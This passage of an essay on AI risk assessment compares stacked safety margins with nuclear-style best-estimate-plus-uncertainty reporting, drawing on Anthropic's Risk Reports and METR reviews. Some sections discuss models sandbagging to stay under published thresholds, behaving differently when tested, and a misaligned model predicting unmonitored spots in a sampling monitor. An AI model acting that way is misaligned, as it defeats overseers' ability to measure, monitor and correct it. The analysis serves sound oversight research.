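An AI developer can easily exceed its compute buffer in this way. Anthropic's original buffer, for example, was sixfold. Suppose a model line is due for testing after each fourfold rise in effective compute, which grows ninefold a year.

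| What the buffer has to cover | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Growth until the next tests are due | 4 | 4 |
| Another month to complete the tests | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Ability missed because of weak elicitation | 2 | 9.6 |
| Random error in the score | 1.5 | 14.4 |

The last two factors are invented. Each factor is well below six, so someone who considered them one at a time could say each time that the buffer was large enough, but together they amount to more than twice the buffer.

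The usual objection to stacking applies to multiplying the last factor in full, because random error is as likely to make the score too high as too low. But the developer should expect growth, delay and weak elicitation in these amounts. They are not unlikely extremes that partly cancel, and they already come to 9.6 without any random error.

In some of Anthropic's 2024 tests, one margin had to cover both weak elicitation and capability growth, though nothing indicates that a model passed a threshold unnoticed. It has been inferred, but not documented, that a late test, weak elicitation and random error have all reduced the same margin at once.

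An assessor who uses one margin to cover several gaps becomes too lenient. This is the reverse of the double counting described in the section on elicitation and fine-tuning, where an assessor added two margins for one gap and became too cautious. A single assessment could contain both errors, and an outsider who saw only the final verdict could not tell which was larger.

### Errors outside the calculation

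Pessimistic inputs do not correct errors in the calculation itself. Mesmous and Kowalski raised this problem with the Canadian method of setting plant conditions at their worst permitted values. Its users assumed that the pessimistic conditions would also compensate for errors in the simulation program, but those errors were generally unknown, so nobody could tell whether the conditions were pessimistic enough to do so.

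In Mesmous and Kowalski's example, the traditional approach was cautious enough, even though it made no separate allowance for errors in the program. With the worst permitted values, it gave about 13 seconds between the later shutdown signal and dryout, compared with 45 seconds under the new method. But they had arbitrarily set the size of the program's errors at 10% because its accuracy was not yet known, so they advised treating the result with caution.

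Conservative assumptions can make up for an inaccurate program more easily than for an accident missing from the analysis. El-Shanawany argues that when analysts have treated every known accident sequence conservatively, they tend to believe that they have allowed for the unknown ones too. As evidence that they have not, El-Shanawany cites three severe accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years.

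How strongly this record counts against the risk models depends on what they predicted. If they typically predicted one severe accident in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years was only about 0.05%. If they predicted one in 10,000, the chance was 19%, and the record would not be surprising. El-Shanawany also concedes that hazards vary from site to site and that reactor designs have improved. The record is a reasonable warning that the models may leave out important dangers, but it doesn't measure how much risk they leave out.

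### Models that hide what they can do

AI assessors face a source of error that reactor analysts do not, because a model might deliberately perform badly during a test and a pump cannot. The allowances described in earlier sections all start from a measured score, so they are only as reliable as that score. If a model hides an ability completely and scores zero, multiplying the score by any margin still gives zero.

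Partial hiding can also defeat a large margin. The assessor described earlier combined three allowances into a factor of 60. That assessor will pass a model that is exactly at the threshold but performs as if it had a hundredth of its effective compute. If the model performs as if it had a fortieth, the assessor will catch it, but only a factor of 1.5 will be left to cover missed elicitation, attacker fine-tuning and growth.

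Developers also publish many of their thresholds, and published documents can end up in training data. A model that was deliberately underperforming could in principle aim for a score that stays below the threshold even after the developer adds a margin, however large. This is an inference, and there is no known case of a model doing it on a test of dangerous abilities.

The evidence that models can hide their abilities is stronger. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when instructed to, though this does not show that it would do so without instructions. Other evaluators reported in 2026 that newer models more often said they were being tested, and that models increasingly solved hard problems without showing their reasoning. Testers therefore have less evidence of why a model failed.

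A model may recognize a test and still do its best. Recognition is a greater concern in tests of how a model behaves, because the model could behave well during the test and differently elsewhere. Running such a test a thousand times would make the result more precise but no more representative of the model's behavior outside the test.

### Sudden jumps

The Safety Case Forum gives the example of a tsunami that is only slightly higher than a plant's protective wall but could cause catastrophic damage. In its guide, the Forum warns that cliff edges like this, and unusual failures in general, deserve particular attention when a technology is new, because analysts are then less likely to be cautious enough.

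AI tests have already shown jumps of this kind. On the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that it could complete. Multiplying the older model's score by any factor would still have given an assessor an estimate of zero.

The underlying ability may have improved more smoothly than the test results did. If an attack requires 30 steps in a row and a model gets each one right 85% of the time, it completes the attack in less than 1% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time. Testers can see such a jump coming only if they record progress on each step. A compute buffer set from complete successes would give no warning, even if it were generous in effective compute.

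### How much a larger margin helps

The effect of errors outside the calculation can be written as a simple formula. Let *q* be the probability that the test result is invalid, for example because the model hid its ability. Let *a* be the chance that a verdict of "below" is wrong if the test is valid, and *b* the chance that it is wrong if the test is invalid. Then:

- total chance of a wrong verdict = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

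Suppose that *q* is 5% and *b* is 20%. (Both are invented, and the table assumes at first that a larger margin does not change *b*.)

| Chance of error if the test is valid | Total chance of error |
|---|---|
| 5% (a true 95th percentile) | 5.8% |
| 0.24% (the 60-fold stack) | 1.2% |
| 0.01% (a still larger stack) | 1.0% |

The 60-fold stack appears to leave a 1 in 420 chance of error, but the actual chance is about 1 in 80. Making the stack larger hardly helps, because the total chance of error cannot fall below 1%. The assessor would do better to look for signs of hidden ability. If that work halved *q*, the total with the 60-fold stack would fall to about 0.7%.

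This understates the value of a large margin in one respect. If a model hides only part of its ability, or testers have made some other error of limited size, a larger margin will cover more of these errors and *b* will fall. The margin can cover an error even if nobody knows its cause. Because assessors in a young field probably have not thought of every way a test can fail, this is the best argument for keeping margins larger than the known uncertainties require.

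Navaie (2026) takes this position in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Safety researchers must show that a system will not do something dangerous, even when evidence is sparse and the system may behave differently under test. Navaie therefore calls for "very conservative inference", with stricter evidence for claims whose failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. Navaie does not propose a fixed numerical target like those in aviation, because AI lacks the necessary failure data.

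Navaie adds that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. That can be true, but it is easy to overstate. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, 100 of the dangerous ones hide it and pass, and all 800 harmless models pass. Of the 900 models that pass, 11% are hiding something, slightly more than the 10% of all models. But the share that are dangerous falls from 20% to 11%. A pass is still reassuring, though much less so than if no model could hide that it was dangerous.

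Outside checks can find errors that no internal margin covers, because an outsider may not share the developer's assumptions. Such checks seem rare in the research literature. In Navaie's pilot review of ten papers on AI alignment, nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, one person coded it, and it covers research papers, not developers' assessments of their own models.

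Choosing stronger safeguards than a test result calls for is more robust than adjusting the score upward, because it does not depend on the test being valid. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for novel weapons but deployed the corresponding protections anyway. If the model had been hiding its ability, a larger multiplier on its score might not have changed that judgment, but the protections would still have been in place.

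## Reporting a best estimate with its uncertainty

A developer can keep a large margin for unforeseen errors and still tell outsiders what it knows about the other errors. Reactor analysts do something like this with a method called best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU). AI developers could report capability this way too, although some parts of the method apply to AI much better than others.

### A BEPU calculation step by step

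Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026), in *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification*, work through a fairly small pipe break in a pressurized-water reactor. The BEPU part of their analysis goes as follows:

1. Choose the accident and the limit. The break is 3 to 8 inches wide, and the metal cladding around the fuel has to stay below 600 °C.
2. Take a realistic model. Yu and colleagues used a standard industry code that had already passed validation.
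3. Give each uncertain input a distribution. There were 46 inputs. For example, the break was equally likely to be any size in its range, and emergency injection started after a delay of 15 to 27 seconds.
4. Draw a value for every input at random, run the code and record the highest cladding temperature. Repeat this 59 times.
5. Compare a stated percentile of the results with the limit. Regulators commonly want 95% confidence that the 95th percentile is below it.

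Five of the 59 runs went over 600 °C, so the reactor failed the test.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the worst combination of the five most influential inputs. With those values, the temperature passed 1,000 °C, the most their simulation could handle. None of the five values was very unusual on its own, since their estimated probabilities were between 1 in 20 and 1 in 3, but the probability of all five together was only about 1 in 26,000. An analyst who stacked conservative assumptions would have reported a case like this one without its probability.

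The BEPU result still contains a lot of deliberate caution. The usual limit for cladding is 1,200 °C, and Yu and colleagues halved it because their code models the core too coarsely to show local hot spots. They also assumed that the high-pressure injection pumps were unavailable, although the probability of that in this accident is about 0.12%. When the pumps worked, no run exceeded the limit.

Their own method adds information that the BEPU verdict leaves out. Using 72 further runs, they estimated an 83% chance of meeting the limit without the high-pressure pumps, with an average margin of 208 °C when the reactor did meet it. After accounting for how rarely those pumps fail, they put the chance at 99.98%. A regulator might still want the reactor to pass without the pumps, but it is much more useful to know that the reactor fails by a little in a rare situation than to know only that it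 fails.

### Where the number 59 comes from

The figure comes from a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Suppose an analyst makes *N* independent random runs.

1. Each run has a 95% chance of landing at or below the true 95th percentile.
2. The chance that all *N* runs land there is 0.95^*N*.
3. Otherwise at least one run is above the 95th percentile, and so the highest run is too. The chance of this is 1 − 0.95^*N*.
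4. With 58 runs the chance is 94.9%, and with 59 it is 95.2%.

So 59 is the smallest number of runs for which the highest result is an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. For other standards, the formula is:

- *N* ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(percentile)

The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the shape of any distribution. An analyst needs 59 runs whether the model has five uncertain inputs or 46, which helps when each run is slow. The draws must be independent, though. Yu and colleagues used a sampling method that spreads the draws evenly over each input's range, so their 95% confidence is only approximate.

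The highest of 59 results also varies widely from one set of runs to another. If the results are lognormal with a spread of 1, it is typically about 1.9 times the true 95th percentile, and one time in 20 it is more than 4.4 times that percentile. More runs reduce this problem. With 93, the analyst can use the second-highest result with the same confidence. If each run takes little compute, it is better to do thousands and read off the percentile directly.

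### Fifty-nine attackers

In an AI test, each "run" could be one person's attempt to get dangerous help from a model. Suppose an assessor is worried about people with a biology degree, a few thousand dollars and two months to spare. The assessor recruits 59 such people at random and scores each one's best effort. The assessor can then be 95% confident that the highest score is at least as high as the population's 95th percentile score. If the test is pass-or-fail and all 59 fail, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the population would succeed.

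The bound applies only to the population the assessor sampled, so it doesn't cover a government's hackers. Similarly, 59 attempts by a single red team would mainly measure luck and variation within that team. Assessors can't recruit a random sample of terrorists, so in practice they sample volunteers who resemble the attackers they have in mind, and someone has to argue that the resemblance is close enough.

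Even for the right population, the 95th percentile may be too low a target. Among 100 attackers, the chance that at least one is above the 95th percentile is 99.4%, and for a biological weapon one success could be enough. The assessor would need 2,995 participants to bound the 99.9th percentile with 95% confidence, which would cost about $37 million at the cost per person of Active Site's laboratory trial.

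Redwood Research's approach requires a red team at least as capable as the attackers, so it does not need a random sample. The bound then depends on a judgment about relative skill, and Wilks's formula no longer gives the confidence level.

### A possible format for AI

BEPU is useful for AI mostly because of the order of its steps. Assessors would estimate each quantity without deliberate bias, combine the estimates, and then apply their caution once, where readers can see it. The example below reuses the invented allowances from the 60-fold stack, adds uncertainty about where the threshold lies, and measures everything in effective compute.

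| Line in the report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Measured score | Equivalent to 1/40 of the threshold (refusals removed, 50 million tokens per attempt) |
| Elicitation beyond the test | Median 2, 95th percentile 5 |
| Skill added by attacker fine-tuning | Median 1.5, 95th percentile 3 |
| Growth before the next test | Median 2, 95th percentile 4 |
| Threshold lower than assumed | Median 1, 95th percentile 5.2 |
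| Correlations | 0.5 between elicitation and fine-tuning, none elsewhere |
| Combined allowance | Median 6, 95th percentile 58 |
| Best estimate (median) | 15% of the threshold |
| Chance of being over before the next test | 8% |
| Policy margin | Strengthen safeguards if the chance is above 5% |
| Decision | Strengthen safeguards |

To get the combined allowance, the assessor multiplies the medians and adds up the variances, with an extra term for the correlation *r* between the first two allowances:

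- combined spread = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + *s*₄² + 2*rs*₁*s*₂) = 1.38
- 95th percentile = 6 × exp(1.645 × 1.38) ≈ 58

The 5% tolerance amounts to a 9.7-fold margin on top of the median allowance, and it is the only deliberate caution in the calculation. The format also requires the assessor to specify whether the best estimate is the median or the mean, which matters here because the median is 15% of the threshold and the mean is 39%.

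Stacking the four 95th percentiles would have given an allowance of about 310. The next table applies both methods to three models that differ only in their measured scores.

| Measured level | Best estimate (median) | Chance of being over | Verdict with the stack | Decision at a 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/200 of the threshold | 3% of the threshold | 0.5% | Not ruled out | Keep existing safeguards |
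| 1/40 | 15% | 8% | Not ruled out | Strengthen |
| 1/8 | 75% | 42% | Not ruled out | Strengthen |

The stacked conservative assumptions lead to the same conclusion for all three, although the third is about 80 times as likely as the first to be over the threshold. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know about this difference.

The format also tells readers which research would help. For the middle model, halving the spread of the elicitation allowance lowers the chance of being over from 8% to 6%, and the decision stays the same. Halving the uncertainty about the threshold lowers it to 4%, which would clear the model. A developer with money for one more study should therefore spend it on finding out what the scores mean in the real world. (The study might also show that the threshold is lower than anyone thought, in which case the chance would go up.)

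### What Anthropic's Risk Reports contain

Anthropic's Risk Reports, a series that began in February 2026, are the closest thing to this format in current use. Anthropic's policy requires each report to cover the dangers the company considers, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It doesn't require numbers in any particular form, so Anthropic could adopt a format like the one above without changing the policy.

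The first report, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), rates overall risk in words. It rates sabotage by AI systems and help with known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", automated research as "very low", and novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic applies these ratings both to the risk its own models add and to the total risk if every developer behaved the same way. Some of the supporting evidence is numerical, including scores, given with ranges, from the trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon.

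Anthropic doesn't calculate the ratings from the scores, and it gives three reasons: it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and the tests are harmless stand-ins for the real work. In the planning trial, for example, everyone who used Claude Opus 4 made critical errors, even though the group's average score was high. Each of these difficulties could be a line in the table with a wide distribution.

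Verbal ratings can show whether a risk rose or fell, but not by how much. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from its models' own harmful actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised the rating to "low", as The Next Web reported. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk had grown by 10% or become ten times larger.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to a quantitative model. It divides the risk from misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways its developer would find clearly unacceptable) into several kinds. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treats the risk from each kind as a product:

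- risk = probability that the problem occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic then fills in the terms with phrases such as "very unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The vagueness of these phrases compounds in the same way as the caution in conservative numbers. If each of three phrases could stand for values that differ by a factor of five, the product could differ by a factor of 125.

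The August report follows this format on one point. Anthropic concluded that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. It published both its best estimate and the level it chose after adding a single margin at the end, but it did not state the size of that margin. Mowshowitz, who doubts that anyone has strict definitions of these levels, would have been inclined to say "medium".

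Numbers would also make disagreements easier to understand. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and it judged that its models had not reached it by July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. These positions may be nearly identical. Suppose Anthropic's best estimate had been that AI made progress 1.6 times as fast, with a 95th percentile of 2.2. The chance of a true doubling would then be about 12%, so "not crossed" would be the best guess and "plausibly crossed" would also be right. Or the two organizations may be far apart. From the verdicts alone, a reader can't tell. (The estimate of 1.6 is invented.)

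The August report does have at least one measurement of this kind. An unreleased model scored 62.8% on CoBench, a researcher-substitution test in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those an earlier model could diagnose reliably. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Readers can follow the 22-point gap in the next report. The 85% estimate has no range, though it is surely the less certain of the two numbers.

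### From capability to risk

A capability estimate doesn't give the probability of harm. To estimate that probability, quantitative risk models split a disaster into parts that people can estimate separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions two proposals from 2025 that adapt practice from nuclear power and aviation. Wisakanto and colleagues propose systematic methods for identifying and analyzing risks, and Campos and colleagues propose a framework for managing them. But Ziosi and colleagues find that developers and researchers have so far made comparatively little use of established risk methods for frontier AI. Anthropic's February report cites a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI on converting capability evaluations into risk assessments, and adds that current methods still involve a great deal of uncertainty.

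A simple model shows how this works and where the uncertainty comes from. It multiplies the number of serious attempts a year to start an epidemic by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and then by the factor by which AI raises that chance. The last input uses real data, the Active Site trial's pooled estimate of 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.6), but the other two are invented.

| Input | Median | 95th percentile |
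|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success without AI | 2% | 10% |
| Multiplier from AI | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.0028 (one in 360 years) | 0.029 (one in 35 years) |

The median without AI is one success in 500 years. The absolute estimate is extremely uncertain, with a 5th percentile of about one in 3,700 years. Almost none of this uncertainty comes from the trial. If Active Site had measured the multiplier perfectly, the 95th percentile would still be 9.7 times the median, instead of 10.3 times.

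The relative increase doesn't depend on the two invented inputs, because they cancel. An assessor who knows very little about the risk itself can therefore still estimate fairly precisely how much a model changes it in relative terms. A good report would give both the relative and absolute figures and make clear that the relative one is much better supported.

Even the relative figure depends on how the model is built. If an attack needs three difficult tasks and AI multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.4, the overall multiplier is 2.7. But the overall risk could also rise by less than novices' success does, because many outbreaks might not involve novices. That would explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters thought a fivefold increase in novices' success would only double the risk. Their answer fits a model in which novices account for a quarter of the original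 risk, since 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2. Writing the model down lets people debate whether a quarter is the right share.

### Estimating without a validated model

The most serious argument against using BEPU for AI is that the method needs a trustworthy model, which is why the IAEA makes an exception for poorly understood systems. Nobody has validated a way to convert a test score into effective compute, let alone into a number of deaths. An AI developer that claimed the nuclear standard of 95% confidence in a 95th percentile would be implying a reliability that its methods haven't been shown to have.

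This is a good reason to avoid the nuclear label, but it isn't a reason to stack conservative assumptions. An assessor who multiplies a score by 60 is also using an unvalidated model, but hasn't stated it. Where no one has a sensible distribution for an input, the assessor can use a conservative value, say so, and put distributions on the other inputs.

AI developers have an advantage over reactor analysts because they can check their predictions against a new model every few months. Suppose a developer publishes 90% ranges for the next model's scores on 20 tests. About 18 of the scores should fall inside their ranges. If the ranges are well calibrated and the errors are independent, the chance that 14 or fewer do is only about 1%, so that result would show that the developer was overconfident. Such checks can validate forecasts of scores and growth, but not inferences from scores to harm.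 Assessors will need trials with people to test those inferences, and should be modest about their conclusions.

For a few questions, the plausible range is too wide for a percentile to mean much. In its August report, Anthropic considered that self-reinforcing AI research might produce between a thousand and ten billion times as much effective progress in a year, and its staff had no consensus on how likely severe consequences were. It is better to treat an input like that as a separate scenario with its own plan than to fold it into a 95th percentile.

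### When experts supply the numbers

Many of the distributions would come from judgment, which can be poor. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low", partly because of how Anthropic had interpreted a survey about the use of its model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers from people. A distribution based on such a survey would have the same weaknesses.

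Asking more experts helps less when their errors are correlated, as they can be when the experts have read the same papers and know the same people. Averaging the answers of 14 experts cuts the typical error to 27% of one expert's if their errors are independent, but only to 73% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Still, the verdicts already depend on expert judgment, because somebody at the company has to decide that a score is "far enough" below a threshold. METR was able to point to the weak step in Anthropic's reasoning because it could see how Anthropic had reached its conclusion. That is much harder with a bare "not ruled out". Publishing each expert's answers separately, along with how well they did on questions that testers could check, would allow more of this scrutiny.

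Outside reviewers need independence and access as well as numbers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. METR had much more access for its November review of the section on automated research.

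### Attackers who choose their inputs

BEPU treats inputs as random, but a capable attacker can deliberately set several of them to their worst values. In the reactor example, someone who controlled all five influential inputs could make a 1-in-26,000 case certain. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it can make no guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

Assessors should therefore treat the factors an attacker controls differently from those nobody controls. For each class of attacker, they can set elicitation and fine-tuning at the best that class could achieve, preferably by having testers carry out both. They should still treat measurement error, growth and the meaning of the threshold as random. BEPU already allows this mixture, since it combines random inputs with a cautious assumption about which pumps work.

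In the example above, the chance of being over the threshold before the next test was 8% averaged over all attackers, but it is 40% for an attacker who always gets the full factor of 5 from elicitation and 3 from fine-tuning. Reporting only the 8% would be badly misleading if such attackers are common or if one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer should report both figures, with its estimate of how many attackers belong to each class.

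Models might adapt too. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a 25% sample of the internal exchanges in which a model using common coding tools might do something consequential. If a misaligned model misbehaved in ten such exchanges, a random sample would have a 94% chance of including at least one of them. However, Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the places its monitoring doesn't cover. If the model misbehaved only there, the sample would never include the misbehavior. An assessor can't fix this by widening the distribution, so the report should give a separate result for a model that knows how the monitoring works.

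### False precision and adjustable inputs

"An 8% chance" sounds like a measurement, and readers may forget that half of it rests on somebody's guess. An assessor can partly fix this by writing "roughly 1 in 10", showing how the estimate changes under other assumptions, and listing what it leaves out. The estimate will still leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed. In August, Anthropic retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low", in the same report that disclosed the lapse in its biological-weapons filters. A range based on what the company believed in February would not have accounted for the filters not running.

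Adjustable inputs are a bigger problem than false precision. In the example above, if an assessor reduces the spread of the threshold estimate from 1 to 0.6, the chance that the model is over the threshold falls from 8% to just under 5%, and it no longer needs stronger safeguards. Few outsiders could say which spread is right, and a company with a release date has a reason to prefer the smaller one.

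Developers already have this freedom. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If developers publish their distributions, reviewers can at least see which number changed. Developers could make manipulation harder by publishing them, along with the tolerance, before they test the model.

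### Smaller steps

A developer that isn't ready to publish distributions can start by listing every assumption that leans one way or the other. For OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, such a list might begin like this:

| Choice | Effect on the estimate of danger | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Counting refused questions as correct | Raises it | 2 to 7 points compared with leaving them out |
| Using written questions to stand for laboratory work | Probably raises it | Unknown |
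| Adding no margin for better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs | Lowers it | Unknown |

Even with two sizes unknown, the list shows that the assumptions don't all shift the estimate in the same direction, so calling the whole assessment conservative requires further argument. The list also makes double counting easier to spot, because two entries that cover the same gap appear next to each other.

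The other easy step is to publish a best estimate beside the cautious bound, as Anthropic did in August, in words rather than numbers. If both lead to the same decision, readers don't need to argue about the margin. If they don't, the developer knows that its decision depends on caution and can explain why that caution is justified.
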